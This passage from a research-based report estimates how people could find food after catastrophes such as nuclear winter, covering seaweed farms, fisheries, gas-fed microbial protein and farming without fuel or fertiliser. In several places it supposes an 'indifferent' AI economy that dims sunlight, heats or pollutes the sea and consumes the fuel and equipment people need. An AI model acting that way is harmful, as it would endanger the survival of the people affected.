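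Trade is a more serious weakness. Governments banned food exports during the price rises of 2007–08, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic and after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and those shocks were far smaller than a nuclear winter would be. Bans by a few large exporters could lead other countries to impose their own. Even without bans, poor harvests would leave less food to import. *Food Trade Disruption After Global Catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) modelled the trade network and found that a loss of sunlight could cut imports by 50–100% in many countries.

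Rivers and colleagues reply that countries such as Australia and Argentina would still have food to sell, and that governments would feel less need to ban exports if they knew how to produce more. *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research on which places would best withstand global catastrophes. Australia did well in the widest range of cases, but it still needed continued trade and cooperation. This need gives a country with surplus food a reason to keep selling it, although a frightened government might stop anyway.

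Even the model's cases "without trade" assume a good deal of cooperation. In these cases, countries don't trade food with each other, but food moves freely within each country and farmers can still get fertiliser, seed and pesticides. If those supplies also failed, yields would fall further.

### Doubts about the soot

Researchers also disagree about how dark the sky would become. *Extinction of the human species* contrasts Xia's estimate of more than five billion deaths with work by Jon Reisner and colleagues, who predict that burning cities would produce less soot and that it would spread less widely. Xia's team defends the higher estimates by pointing to the forest fires in Canada in 2017 and in Australia in 2019–20. Sunlight heated the smoke from these fires and lifted it high into the stratosphere, where it stayed for months. But the fires put at most 0.02 million tonnes of soot there,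 less than a seven-thousandth of the amount in the standard case. They show that smoke can rise this way, but not how much soot a burning city would produce.

If Reisner is right, feeding people after a nuclear war would be much easier. Xia's team also modelled a war that released 47 million tonnes of soot and cut crop production by up to half. If people ate all the animal feed, wasted nothing and shared food equally across the world, there would be enough for everyone even without new foods.

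The amount of soot matters less for side-effect extinction, because an AI economy could dim the sun more than any war could. Crops in fields and greenhouses would produce less as the light faded. People could still make sugar from wood and grow fungi in complete darkness, for as long as they had wood, working equipment and enough warmth.

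## Could the sea feed people, and what could industry do to it?

If the sky darkened, tropical seaweed farms could in theory become a large source of food, animal feed and fuel within about a year. The same farms would do much worse if the sea were heating up. Fish could supply only about 1% of the calories that eight billion people need, but they would be plenty for a few thousand survivors.

### What seaweed needs

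In *Seaweed as a Resilient Food Solution After a Nuclear War* (2024), Florian Jehn and colleagues simulated farms of *Gracilaria tikvahiae*, an edible red seaweed, in the climates that would follow nuclear wars. Simulated production reached the equivalent of 45% of human food demand in around 9–14 months, using a small fraction of the ocean's area.

Growth models of this kind usually take the fastest growth a plant is capable of and scale it down for each condition that falls short:

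growth = maximum growth × light × temperature × nutrients × salinity

Each factor lies between 0 and 1, so a severe shortage of one thing can stop growth even if everything else is ideal. The curves depend on the species. *Modeling approach to regime shifts of primary production in shallow coastal ecosystems* (2008) gives formulas for *Ulva*, or sea lettuce. Its light factor is I/(I + K), where I is the light and K is the level at which the factor equals one half, about 12 watts per square metre. A tropical sea surface receives perhaps 90 watts per square metre of light that plants can use, averaged over day and night, which gives a factor of 0.89. If soot blocked 70% of that light, the factor would drop to 0.70, and growth would fall by only about a fifth.

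A plant short of nitrogen can gain more from extra nutrients than it loses to the soot. The model's nitrogen factor is (N − 10)/(N − 7), where N is the plant's nitrogen in milligrams per gram of dry weight. The factor is 0.91 for a well-fed plant with 42 milligrams and 0.40 for a nitrogen-poor one with 12. Growth stops at 10 milligrams.

*Gracilaria tikvahiae* copes with water between 20 and 30 °C, according to *Seaweed cultivation* (Hinge, Grilo and colleagues, 2025), which builds on Jehn's growth estimates. Salinity matters because seaweed swells in fresher water and shrinks in saltier water, but a war would have little effect on salinity in the open sea.

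### Why growth improves as the war gets worse

Sunlight warms the top of the sea, and the warm water floats on colder, denser water below. Algae use up the nitrate and phosphate near the surface. When the algae die, they sink and rot, so the nutrients collect in deep water that is too dark for photosynthesis.

Cooling disturbs these layers because the surface water becomes denser and sinks, and nutrient-rich water rises to replace it. *A new ocean state after nuclear war* (Harrison, Rohr and colleagues, 2022) simulated this for the standard case of 150 million tonnes of soot. The surface layer, which is kept well mixed by wind and cooling, deepened from 75 metres to more than 200, and nitrate-rich water rose from a depth of 125 metres to 80 within four years. More soot causes more cooling and deeper mixing, which is why Jehn's team found that seaweed grew faster after larger wars.

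In Harrison's model, the growth of phytoplankton, the microscopic algae that drift in the sea, fell by nearly half in the months after the war. Deeper mixing of the water carries phytoplankton down into the dark for much of the time, but farmers can keep seaweed near the surface by tying it to ropes a metre or two down. UP MSI's *Seaweed as a Resilient Food Solution After a Nuclear War*, a press release from the Philippine institute where one of Jehn's co-authors works, says that less phytoplankton also leaves more nutrients for seaweed.

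The benefit has limits. In the *Ulva* formula, a 99% loss of light would reduce the light factor to 0.07, and no amount of nitrate could make up for that. Mixing also helps some regions more than others. The research network Ocean Carbon & Biogeochemistry reports that subtropical waters short of nitrate become more productive, while some other regions eventually run short of iron. The sea surface cools by only about 6 °C on average, but shallow coastal seas cool much more. Hinge and colleagues find high yields mainly within 25 degrees of the equator. China and its neighbours, which now grow much of the world's seaweed, would get far less.

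### From seed stock to farms

*Gracilaria* regrows from fragments, so farmers can use part of each harvest to plant the next. Hinge and colleagues assume that farmers plant 12 tonnes of wet seaweed on each hectare and harvest it when it reaches 36 tonnes. The plants shade one another as they become crowded, so the model multiplies growth by exp(−0.513 × (d − 0.4)), where d is the density in kilograms per square metre. This factor is 0.66 just after planting and 0.19 just before harvest. Seaweed that could grow by 15% a day in uncrowded water therefore takes about 29 days to triple in weight instead of eight. If it could grow by only 5% a day in uncrowded water, it takes about 96 days.

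If a fifth of the crop is lost to storms, grazing and harvesting, one hectare yields enough seaweed to plant 2.4 hectares. The world had about 160,000 hectares of seaweed farms in 2015, and Hinge and colleagues estimate that supplying 10% of people's calories would take over 15 million hectares. If all the existing farms held suitable seed, the crop could expand to that area in a little over five harvests, or five months at the faster growth rate. Many farms grow other species or lie in seas that would become too cold, but starting with a tenth as much seed would add only about 11 weeks.

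At the slower growth rate, the same expansion would take about 16 months, so growers would need to multiply their stock in the best waters first. Disease could also delay them. The International Science Council says the industry urgently needs seed banks, nurseries and better ways to identify pathogens.

Building 15 million hectares of seaweed farms in a year would mean adding 41,000 hectares a day, equal to a quarter of the total area farmed in 2015. Jehn's team found that the speed of construction was the main limit on production. The farms use simple equipment, such as ropes and anchors, which helps. Indonesian farmers work floating plots by hand from small boats, and Hinge and colleagues put the labour at 2,477 hours per hectare per year. At that rate, 15 million hectares would employ about 16 million people full-time, not counting the work of drying the crop.

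### Why people couldn't eat most of it

The 45% figure includes seaweed that would be used for animal feed or fuel. ALLFED's *Seaweed Infographic* lists 15% for food, 10% for feed and 50% for biofuels. These seem to be the largest shares of each that seaweed could replace, since they add up to far more than 45%.

Iodine limits how much seaweed people can eat. To get a tenth of their calories from seaweed, people would need to eat about 94 grams dried, or 850 grams fresh, a day. The American guideline for adults is at most 1,100 micrograms of iodine a day, because too much can upset the thyroid gland. So 94 grams of dried seaweed would be within the limit only if each gram contained less than 12 micrograms of iodine, and kelp can contain over a hundred times that. Boiling removes some of the iodine, but also some of the nutrients. Seaweed also has a lot of fibre that people digest poorly.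 Hinge and colleagues think it would be difficult for seaweed to make up much more than 10% of the diet without further processing.

Using seaweed as feed or fuel helps people only if it frees something they can eat. In the best plans for a nuclear winter, governments would already have stopped turning maize into ethanol and cut the grain fed to animals, so seaweed fuel would save no maize. Seaweed could still replace lost grass for cattle, but the 45% figure overstates how many more people would eat.

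The estimate has also changed a lot. *Seaweed as a resilient food solution in nuclear winter* (Jehn, Dingal and colleagues, 2023), an early conference abstract, put the figure at 70% of calorie demand. Hinge and colleagues considered only shallow water within 46 kilometres of a port and found that farms there could produce about 750 million dry tonnes a year for $1,000 a tonne or less, enough to contain about 27% of the calories people need. They call Jehn's model the only published estimate of seaweed growth after a loss of sunlight, so the case for seaweed depends heavily on one model of one species.

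Fresh seaweed is about 89% water, and in a nuclear winter the air over most of the productive areas would be too damp to dry it. Producing a kilogram of dried seaweed by machine takes about 10 kilowatt-hours, nearly four times the energy in the food. Drying enough to supply 10% of the world's calories would take around 350 million tonnes of coal a year, about 4% of what the world mines. Wood-fired kilns could also dry it, at a higher cost. People on the coast could eat it fresh.

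A small group could get a tenth of its calories from a small farm. For 5,000 people, 17 hectares could be enough at a yield of 10 dry tonnes per hectare, which Hinge and colleagues expect from growth of 5% a day.

### Fish

Boats catch 80–120 million tonnes of wild fish and other seafood a year. If half the catch is edible and a kilogram of flesh contains 1,000 kilocalories, 100 million tonnes could meet the full energy needs of about 65 million people, less than 1% of humanity. Fish matters more for its protein and vitamins than for its energy.

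Scherrer, Harrison and colleagues (2020), in *Marine wild-capture fisheries after nuclear war*, modelled how nuclear war would affect this catch. Colder water slows fish growth, and less phytoplankton means less food for fish. In the 150-million-tonne case, the catch fell by about 29% in the second year if people kept fishing as before, and took around 14 years to recover.

Hungry people would probably fish harder. After Tambora erupted in 1815 and crops failed, exports of fish caught in the open waters of the Gulf of Maine rose a hundredfold. In Scherrer's model, heavier fishing raised the catch by at most about 30%, and only for a year or two after smaller wars, before stocks collapsed. When the price of fish rose fivefold, catches were about 75% below normal 15 years later. If fishing had been better managed before the war, the extra fish in the sea could briefly replace roughly 43% (plus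 or minus 35 percentage points) of global animal protein production.

The outlook is better for a small number of survivors. When the cost of fishing rose fivefold in the model, as it might if fuel were scarce, people fished much less and the total mass of fish roughly quadrupled in 15 years. Five thousand people could get all their calories from less than a ten-thousandth of today's catch. They would need fatty fish, seals or another source of fat, because eating only lean meat makes people ill. Small boats, nets and fish traps could be enough if there were still fish in the sea.

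### A hotter sea

Heating the surface, by contrast, reduces mixing. The top layer becomes lighter and mixes less with the cold water below, so fewer nutrients come up. Scherrer and colleagues cite projections for 2100 under very high greenhouse-gas emissions, in which the sea surface warms by 2–4 °C and phytoplankton growth falls by 4–11%. They expect unchecked warming to damage fisheries about as much as a war between the United States and Russia would.

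Seaweed would lose both nutrients and a suitable temperature. *Gracilaria tikvahiae* does well between 20 and 30 °C, so a tropical sea at 28 °C could cool by 8 °C and still suit it, but could warm by only 2 °C. Farmers could move towards the poles or switch species, and UP MSI is already breeding tropical seaweeds to withstand climate change. Moving would not solve the shortage of nutrients, though. Ocean Visions' *Seaweed-Based Products for Decarbonization* cites estimates that growing 6.5 billion dry tonnes a year could take 650 million hectares of sea, or as much as 20 billion hectares, more than half the ocean, where nutrients are scarce.

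Heat can damage wild kelp quickly. In early 2011, the sea off Western Australia was several degrees warmer than usual for more than two months, and kelp forests disappeared from about 100 kilometres of coast. Turf-like algae replaced them, and fish from warmer waters ate the young kelp that might have regrown the forests. The tropical *Gracilaria* farms in Jehn's model might withstand a similar heatwave better, because *Gracilaria* is suited to warmer water than kelp is. But a farmer who lost every plant would also lose the seed for the next crop.

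Acidification is less of a threat to seaweed. Carbon dioxide from the air forms a weak acid in seawater, which makes it harder for corals, oysters and mussels to build their skeletons and shells. Hinge and colleagues describe seaweed as resistant to changes in acidity, and some species grow faster with more carbon dioxide.

### Cooling, mining and dumping

An AI economy could affect every factor in the growth formula. It could also make the crop poisonous.

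| What seaweed needs | Local effects of industry | Global effects of industry |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Mud from dredging and mining; floating structures | Dust or shades that dim the sun |
| Suitable temperature | Warm water from power plants and data centres | Greenhouse gases and waste heat |
| Nutrients | More where industry pumps up deep water | Less mixing as the surface warms |
| Suitable salinity | Brine from desalination; diverted rivers | Little change |
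| Clean water | Oil, metals and other waste | Long-lasting poisons in vast amounts |

At today's scale, cooling water would mostly do local damage. By a rough calculation, each square metre of sea surface gives off about 40 more watts for every degree it warms, so a gigawatt of waste heat would keep 25 square kilometres 1 °C warmer. If all 20 terawatts of energy people now use ended up in coastal water, it could warm about 50 million hectares by 1 °C. That is close to the 55 million hectares where Hinge and colleagues think farmers could grow seaweed for $1,000 a tonne or less. One degree of warming would ruin only the warmest sites, but a much larger AI economy could release enough heat to ruin most sites.

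Cooling could even help seaweed grow in some places. A facility cooled with deep seawater would bring up nitrate. If operators kept the outflow near the surface, the water used to remove each gigawatt of waste heat might supply enough nitrogen for about 15,000 dry tonnes of seaweed a year. An indifferent AI would have no reason to release the water where people could use it, but they could build farms around the outlet if the AI left them alone.

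Mud could block more light than the soot does in the standard war. Light fades exponentially with depth, and in very muddy water a rope 1.5 metres down might get only 5% of the light at the surface. Farmers could raise the ropes, or move them away from the source, since mud usually settles within tens of kilometres. Moving would be harder if ports and floating solar panels took up the sheltered coast, much as machines outbid farmers for land in Critch and Tsimerman's story.

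An oil spill can affect fishing across a whole region. *Impacts of the Deepwater Horizon oil spill evaluated using an end-to-end ecosystem model* estimates that the 2010 spill reduced catches in the Gulf of Mexico by 20–40% the following year and harmed some fisheries into the 2020s.

Metals are a particular problem because seaweed absorbs them from the water and can hold them at thousands of times the surrounding concentration. Ocean Visions' *Low-Carbon Seaweed-Based Product Road Maps* lists heavy metals among the substances that processors must remove before farmers feed seaweed to animals. Safety limits for cadmium allow a 70-kilogram adult about 58 micrograms a day. Someone eating 94 grams of dried seaweed a day would exceed that if the seaweed contained more than about 0.6 milligrams of cadmium per kilogram, and some seaweed on sale today contains more. Seaweed farmed near mines or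 smelters could therefore grow well and still slowly damage the kidneys of people who eat it.

Poisoning the whole ocean would take far more metal. Dissolved copper can stunt many algae at ten micrograms per litre. Raising the top 100 metres of every sea to that level would take about 360 million tonnes of copper, or some 15 years of the world's present mine output. An AI economy would probably have better uses for that copper. Heating the sea wouldn't use up useful material in this way, because nearly all the energy the economy's machines used would turn into heat anyway.

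## How much energy and industry does food without farming need?

Factories could make food from natural gas, without sunlight or soil, using roughly 700 to 900 watts per person. That is seven to nine times the energy in the food, and about a third of the energy the world now uses per person. Growing wheat under lamps takes more than 10,000 watts per person, which is too much to feed most of humanity. For the more efficient methods, energy is a smaller obstacle than the time and machinery needed to build thousands of factories.

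### Microbes fed on natural gas

Some bacteria live on methane, the main component of natural gas. To grow them, a factory bubbles gas and oxygen through a tank of water that contains ammonia and minerals. It then removes the water, which leaves a powder that is about 70% protein. Food microbes can double in number within hours, according to *Navigating adoption barriers for microbial proteins in future food*, so a shortage of bacteria would not delay production for long.

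*Methane Single Cell Protein* (García Martínez, Pearce and colleagues, 2022) estimates the energy used at each stage of production. The bacteria turn nearly half the carbon in the methane they consume into carbon dioxide, which gives them the energy to grow and releases a lot of heat. In addition, 10–20% of the gas passes through the tank unused. As a result, each kilogram of powder takes 21 to 33 kilowatt-hours of gas.

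The liquid leaving the tank is only 1–3% bacteria. A centrifuge thickens it to about 20%, and hot air then dries it to a powder. The drying takes 5.8 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of powder. Running the tank and centrifuge and separating oxygen from air take about 4 more. The whole process takes 31 to 42.5 kilowatt-hours per kilogram.

García Martínez and colleagues put the energy in a kilogram of powder at 6.1 kilowatt-hours, which makes the process 15–20% efficient. But that figure is probably the heat released by burning the powder, which people can't fully digest. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (Richards, 2025) uses a figure from the same manufacturer of about 4,000 kilocalories, or 4.6 kilowatt-hours, per kilogram. With that figure, the efficiency falls to 11–15%, and a person would need to eat about 0.53 kilograms a day. Drying the powder would take more energy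 than people would get from eating it.

### Microbes fed on hydrogen

Other bacteria take their energy from hydrogen and their carbon from carbon dioxide. Factories can make the hydrogen by electrolysis, which uses electricity to split water. Electrolysis can run without fossil fuels, though solar panels would generate little electricity under a dark sky.

García Martínez, Egbejimba and colleagues (2020), in *Potential of microbial protein from hydrogen for preventing mass starvation*, calculated that making a kilogram of bacterial protein powder takes 37.8 kilowatt-hours. Producing hydrogen by electrolysis uses 23.9 of these, and about 30% of that electricity is lost as heat. The bacteria then turn a little over a quarter of the hydrogen's energy into digestible food. Capturing carbon dioxide from the air and drying the powder take 5.8 kilowatt-hours each. A factory could save energy by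 using carbon dioxide from the chimney of a neighbouring cement works or power station.

Treating coal with steam and oxygen at high temperature produces both the hydrogen and the carbon dioxide. Making the powder this way takes about 28 kilowatt-hours of energy per kilogram, mostly from coal.

The paper also estimates that electrolysers for all of humanity's calories would need nearly 600,000 tonnes of platinum, almost nine times the world's reserves. This seems to be a mix-up of kilograms and tonnes. The paper assumes about $8 of platinum per kilowatt of electrolyser and a platinum price of $1,500 an ounce, which works out to about a sixth of a gram per kilowatt. Feeding everyone would take around 3.5 billion kilowatts of electrolysers, or about 600 tonnes of platinum. Mining that much would take three years at the present rate, which would slow construction but not rule it out.

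### Acetate

Another way to turn electricity into food is to make acetate, a salt of the acid in vinegar, and feed it to microbes. In 2022, researchers at the University of California, Riverside and the University of Delaware used electricity to turn carbon dioxide into carbon monoxide, and the carbon monoxide into acetate. They then grew algae, yeast and a fungus on the acetate in complete darkness. Unlike hydrogen, acetate dissolves easily in water, so a grower could feed it to the microbes without the complicated tanks that gases need.

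Each conversion loses energy. Suppose the electrical steps store 30% of their electricity in acetate, the microbes store 40% of that energy in their cells, and people can digest three-quarters of the result. The overall efficiency is then 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.75, or 9%, before counting the energy used for drying. Richards cites a study that gives an efficiency of 4–8% for related ways of making food from electricity. Chemists can also make sugar from carbon dioxide without microbes. In theory that might be 20% efficient, but 4% is more realistic, and nobody has done it on an industrial scale.

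### Fat from gas and coal

German factories made an edible fat from coal during the Second World War. Soldiers reportedly ate up to about 700 kilocalories of this "coal butter" a day. The process turns coal or gas into carbon monoxide and hydrogen, and then into wax. The wax reacts with oxygen to form fatty acids, which combine with glycerol to make the same kind of molecule as in butter or vegetable oil.

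Using yields claimed by Savor, a company that makes such fats, Richards estimates that about 8% of American natural gas could supply as many calories as the whole country eats. This comes to around 290 watts of gas per person, less than half of what it takes to feed someone with gas-fed bacteria. The estimate may leave out some of the energy for processing.

Nobody could live on fat alone, but it would complement a powder that is mostly protein. The main obstacle to making the fat is the supply of glycerol. American glycerol comes from making biodiesel out of crops, so without farming, factories would have to make it from petroleum, which would take about twice the chlorine the country now produces.

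### Crops under lamps

Growing crops under lamps is by far the least efficient option. Richards uses a study of an ideal indoor wheat farm, which needs 393 kilowatt-hours of electricity for each kilogram of dry grain. Each kilogram contains about 3.9 kilowatt-hours of energy, so the farm wastes 99% of its electricity. If the lamps turn 60% of their electricity into usable light and half of each plant is grain, the plants store about 3% of the light energy they receive.

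Richards reports that feeding the United States this way would take almost seven times the country's electricity. US power stations generate about 4,300 terawatt-hours a year for 332 million people, an average of 1.48 kilowatts each. Seven times that is a little over 10 kilowatts per person. The figure from the Soviet BIOS-3 habitat, adjusted for modern lamps, was around 14 kilowatts.

Algae need less light because they use it more efficiently and people can eat nearly the whole organism. But even if they store 4% of the light as food, they need 2.5 kilowatts of it per person. Greenhouses get their light from the sun, but fully climate-controlled ones use about 1.7 kilowatts per person to ventilate, heat, cool and dry the air, even in a favourable climate. The simple plastic greenhouses proposed for a nuclear winter need almost none of this energy, but they only work where the outside air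 is mild enough.

### The methods compared

For microbes and crops, multiplying the kilograms a person eats each day by the kilowatt-hours per kilogram, and dividing by 24 hours, gives the power needed in kilowatts. For electrolysis:

0.53 kg × 37.8 kWh/kg ÷ 24 h ≈ 0.83 kW, or 830 watts.

Making food without farming for eight billion people would take about 6.7 terawatts, a third of the 20 terawatts the world now uses. Electricity makes up 4.8 terawatts, more than the average of about 3.5 terawatts that power stations now generate. The rest is heat for drying and for capturing carbon dioxide.

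The table assumes 2,100 kilocalories per person per day from a single food and no waste. Nobody could live on any of these foods alone, so the table only compares what it takes to produce them.

| Method | Watts per person | Of which electricity | Share of world electricity for 8 billion people | Share of world energy for 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fat from natural gas | About 290, perhaps more | Unknown | Unknown | 12% |
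| Microbes on hydrogen from coal | 620 | 75 | 17% | 25% |
| Microbes on natural gas | 680–930 | 95 | 22% | 27–37% |
| Microbes on hydrogen from electrolysis | 830 | 600 | 140% | 33% |
| Microbes on acetate (rough estimate) | 1,100–2,500 | All | 260–580% | 45–100% |
| Crops in climate-controlled greenhouses | 1,700 | All | 380% | 67% |
| Algae under lamps | At least 2,500 | All | At least 580% | At least 100% |
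| Wheat under lamps | 10,400 | All | 2,400% | 410% |

Generating the electricity from coal or gas would take roughly twice as much energy as fuel, which makes the electrical methods look worse still.

A separate engineering study by Richards gives some support to the figure for gas-fed microbes. His national totals imply about 750 watts per person, including wasted food. The electricity requirement is less certain. An estimate he found in the literature would raise it from 6% to 19% of American electricity output, mainly because it assumes less efficient cooling.

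People would need much less energy if they made only their protein this way and got their other calories from potatoes, grain, or sugar made from wood. García Martínez and colleagues recommend this, and estimate that gas-fed bacteria could meet everyone's protein needs with 13–25% of the world's natural gas, plus some fuel for drying. Gas that is now wasted or hard to sell could provide 56–100% of what the bacteria would eat. Oil companies burn or release about 150 billion cubic metres of this gas a year at the wells and pump another 450 billion back underground.

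### If every crop in America died

In a report written mostly in late 2023 and published in 2025, Adin Richards asked whether a country could survive without any agriculture. He did part of the research while working at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In his main case, every crop dies at once and none can grow again. Americans also have no fish, usable wood or foreign trade, but their industry is undamaged and nobody has died yet. He chose the United States because it has large food stocks and varied industry, and he reasoned that if it couldn't survive, probably no country could.

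The stocks are lowest in September, just before the maize and soybean harvests. If people ate 2,100 kilocalories a day, cut waste from about a third to 13% and used no crops for animal feed or car fuel, the September stocks would last 21–22 months. The December stocks would last almost 70 months. Estimates for world stocks in May range from about 6 to 12 months.

Richards compared several replacements and found gas-fed bacteria the easiest to expand, because the United States already produces enough gas. Feeding everyone in the country would take about 73 million tonnes of powder a year from roughly 700 plants. The plants would use 16% of the country's gas, including fuel to run them, and 6% of its electricity. They would cost about $530 billion to build, or 1.9% of a year's GDP, and about $130 billion a year to run. He estimates that American gas could feed the present population for more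 than five centuries at that rate.

The greatest difficulty is the time it takes to get factories running. Synonym Bio, which helps finance and develop factories of this kind, worked out a construction schedule with Richards using delivery times quoted by equipment makers. The first plant would normally take almost 50 months to reach full production, and later ones about 42. Richards estimates that skipping permits, speeding up deliveries and overlapping some of the work could cut this to 28.8 months for the first plant and 22.4 for later ones.

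Even on the fastest schedule, the September food stocks would therefore run out slightly before the plants were ready, and the country would have to build hundreds of plants at once. Richards himself calls some of the assumed savings unrealistic. But if the crops died in December, even the normal schedule would leave more than a year and a half to spare. Building a few plants before the disaster would also help, because engineers could copy a working design.

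The powder would also be a dangerous diet by itself. Eating 2,100 kilocalories of it a day would provide:

- about 380 grams of protein, roughly twice the safe upper limit for a small adult, though Inuit men once ate nearly as much;
- 49 milligrams of copper, about five times the recommended limit;
- nearly 40 grams of DNA and RNA, ten times the recommended limit, which could cause gout and kidney stones.

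It would also lack essential fats and vitamin C, and provide too little vitamin A and E. Heating the bacteria before drying lets their enzymes break down most of the RNA, and makers of fungal protein already use a similar treatment. Other strains contain far less copper. Factories can make vitamin C from sugar, and the country's stored sugar would be enough to make about a 40-year supply.

Essential fats are harder to replace. In September, stored soybeans and soybean oil contain about a year's supply of omega-6 fats but only six weeks' supply of omega-3. Richards suggests growing duckweed, a tiny water plant, in sealed transparent tubes or, if wood is available, fungi on sugar. He thinks a complete diet is achievable but stresses that nobody has tested one. It is also unclear how long people could stay healthy on an incomplete diet while they worked out how to manufacture the missing nutrients.

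### How fast could the world build the factories?

García Martínez and colleagues estimate that gas-fed bacteria could meet the world's protein needs in 2.5 to 4.5 years. Their main assumption is that builders work around the clock, which cuts construction of a large plant from 87 weeks to 27 but raises its cost from $329 million to $481 million. They also assume work starts within four weeks and each new plant runs at half capacity for its first few months.

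The estimate limits spending to $489 billion a year, what the chemical, power, paper and similar industries normally invest, to allow for shortages of equipment and skilled workers. This would pay for about 1,000 plants a year, each able to produce roughly 100,000 tonnes of powder annually, or about 100 million tonnes in total. Providing everyone with 60 grams of protein a day would take 243 to 388 million tonnes of powder a year, depending on its protein content. Building that much capacity would take 2.4 to 3.8 years, and delays before full production account for the rest of the estimated time.

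By the end of the first year, the factories would supply 7–11% of the world's protein but only about 2% of its calories. With unlimited money, workers and equipment, the factories could supply all of the world's calories in little more than a year, at a cost of $6.1 trillion.

García Martínez and colleagues use the same method in their hydrogen paper and find that meeting the world's protein needs would take about 3 to 10 years. The plants cost more because they must make hydrogen as well as food. The shortest estimate assumes cheap electrolysers and free carbon dioxide from industry.

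These estimates look optimistic beside Synonym Bio's. García Martínez and colleagues based the cost of a gas-fed plant on projections by Unibio, which develops the technology. Synonym Bio used quotes from equipment suppliers to estimate a cost of $752 million for a plant of about the same size, before any extra cost for night work. Inflation explains some of the gap, but the same budget would probably pay for only about half as many plants. Meeting the world's protein needs would then take roughly 5 to 9 years, possibly longer than the darkness would last.

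The construction times differ even more. García Martínez and colleagues used a general formula that relates a factory's cost to its construction time, then reduced the result by about two-thirds. Synonym Bio estimated each step for this particular kind of plant and got 42 to 50 months. Even Richards's most optimistic estimate for an emergency is about 22 months. At that speed, people would need other food for about two years, and gas-fed bacteria would help only in a catastrophe that lasted longer.

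### The factories that exist today

The industry that would have to grow this fast is very small. The Finnish company Solar Foods, which grows bacteria for food using hydrogen and carbon dioxide, opened its first commercial-scale factory near Helsinki in 2024. Its planned capacity is 160 tonnes a year, which could supply all the calories for about 800 people or the protein for about 5,000.

Gas-fed plants are larger, but they mostly make animal feed. A joint venture between the American company Calysta and the feed producer Adisseo built one in Chongqing, China. It has a capacity of 20,000 tonnes a year, enough calories for about 100,000 people. To match the methane model, builders would have to add the equivalent of about 5,000 such plants every year.

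Large plants have been built before. In the 1980s, Imperial Chemical Industries ran a British plant that could make up to about 75,000 tonnes of bacterial protein a year from methanol, a liquid fuel usually made from natural gas. Some Soviet plants that fed microbes on petroleum wax were reportedly larger. The British plant closed because it couldn't make money, which would matter less in a famine. But no country has built hundreds of such plants at once.

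### What the factories depend on

These foods need no farmland, but they depend on much of the rest of an industrial economy. The table gives Richards's estimates of what it would take to build and run enough gas-fed factories for the United States.

| Need | Purpose | Amount for the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Chillers | Remove the heat the bacteria give off | About 60 times a year's American sales |
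| Spray dryers | Turn wet bacteria into powder | 16 times a year's sales |
| Centrifuges | Remove most of the water | 1.4 times a year's sales |
| Stainless steel | Tanks, pipes and other equipment | 53% of a year's production |
| Anhydrous ammonia | Nitrogen for protein | About 3 times present production |
| Workers | Run the plants | Wages equal to 11% of the chemical industry's |

The worst shortages appear to be of chillers and dryers. Richards points out that factories can switch products quickly in an emergency. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a Ford parts plant made 50,000 ventilators in five months. But making ventilators is much easier than increasing the output of large industrial chillers sixtyfold, and he is unsure whether manufacturers could do that in time.

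Ammonia should be easier to find because farmers whose crops have died won't need it for fertiliser. American factories make enough nitrogen fertiliser of all kinds to supply the nitrogen for about 93% of the powder, and bacteria with less protein would need less nitrogen. But ammonia plants run mainly on natural gas, so losing the gas supply would cut off the bacteria's ammonia as well as their food.

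The plants also need a reliable power grid. More than half their electricity goes to chillers, and another 28% goes to separating oxygen from air, which takes large compressors. If the power failed, dense cultures would use up their dissolved oxygen within minutes and begin to die. To restart a plant, operators would have to clean the tanks and grow a new culture from a pure stock. Mixtures of methane and oxygen can also explode, so operators need gas sensors and the skill to use them. The United States imports much of its electrical equipment, and Richards could not determine whether the country could make enough sensors on its own.

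These requirements limit how much factory food could help prevent side-effect extinction, because an AI economy would use most of the same equipment and fuel. But a small group would need modest amounts. Five thousand people living entirely on gas-fed bacteria would need about 960 tonnes of powder a year, six times the planned capacity of Solar Foods' factory. Making it would take 3 to 5 megawatts of power, about half a megawatt of it as electricity. Feeding the same group on lamp-grown wheat would take more than 50 megawatts.

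But a small plant needs nearly as many kinds of equipment as a large one, and someone has to make the spare parts. García Martínez and colleagues suggest a simpler process: letting the bacteria settle in trays, boiling them instead of spray-drying, and using ordinary air instead of pure oxygen. They still think large factories are more realistic, because a small community would struggle to control the process safely or obtain the right bacteria and nutrients.

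## What could people eat if industry stopped, or stopped serving them?

If electricity and industry failed everywhere while the sun still shone, the world's main crops might yield 52–65% as much as they do now. In principle, that could feed most of humanity, but much of the food would be far from the people who needed it. If an AI economy used up the fuel, fertiliser and electricity, people would be in a similar position, and they might lose the farmland too.

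### Farming without fuel or fertiliser

The yield estimates come from a model by Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues (2023), in *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*. They divided the world's fields into cells about nine kilometres across and compared the yields of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat with the inputs farmers used in each cell. The model also allows for climate and soil. In simplified form, it is:

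ln(yield) = b₀ + b₁ × nitrogen + b₂ × pesticides + b₃ × irrigation + b₄ × machinery + climate and soil

The computer finds the values of b that best fit the data. Because the model predicts the logarithm of yield, losing an input cuts yields by a percentage. If b₄ were 0.4, for example, losing machinery would cut yields by a third.

Moersdorf and colleagues then gave the model only the inputs that would remain after a worldwide power failure. In the first year, farmers have enough stored diesel to run their tractors, but only about a tenth of their usual fertiliser and pesticides, and powered irrigation pumps stop. After that, the stocks are empty and cattle pull the ploughs. One animal works five hectares, and its manure supplies about 40 kilograms of nitrogen a year, or 8 kilograms per hectare. Synthetic fertiliser now supplies an average of roughly 74 kilograms per hectare.

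| Crop | Yield loss in the first year | Yield loss once stocks run out |
|---|---|---|
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |
| Maize | 30% | 48% |
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |

García Martínez and colleagues quote a 37% loss for wheat without industrial inputs, but that is the figure for the first year.

Yields fall most in places that use the most inputs. They fall by about 26% in Africa in both periods. In North America and Oceania, they fall by about 30% in the first period and almost 48% in the second, and parts of Central Europe lose up to 75%. A separate study, *Agricultural input shocks affect crop yields more in the high-yielding areas*, found a similar pattern.

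The real losses would probably be larger. The model leaves out seed, tools and farmers' skill because no suitable worldwide data exist. Most maize farmers plant hybrid seed, which they buy every year because its offspring grow less well. The model also compares places that use farm machines today with places that don't, where people already have ploughs, trained animals and suitable seed. Iowa would have none of these at first. An earlier estimate based on pre-industrial yields put the loss at 60%. Rice yields in the model also rise by over 10% when farmers stop using pesticides, which looks wrong.

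### Hands, animals and wood

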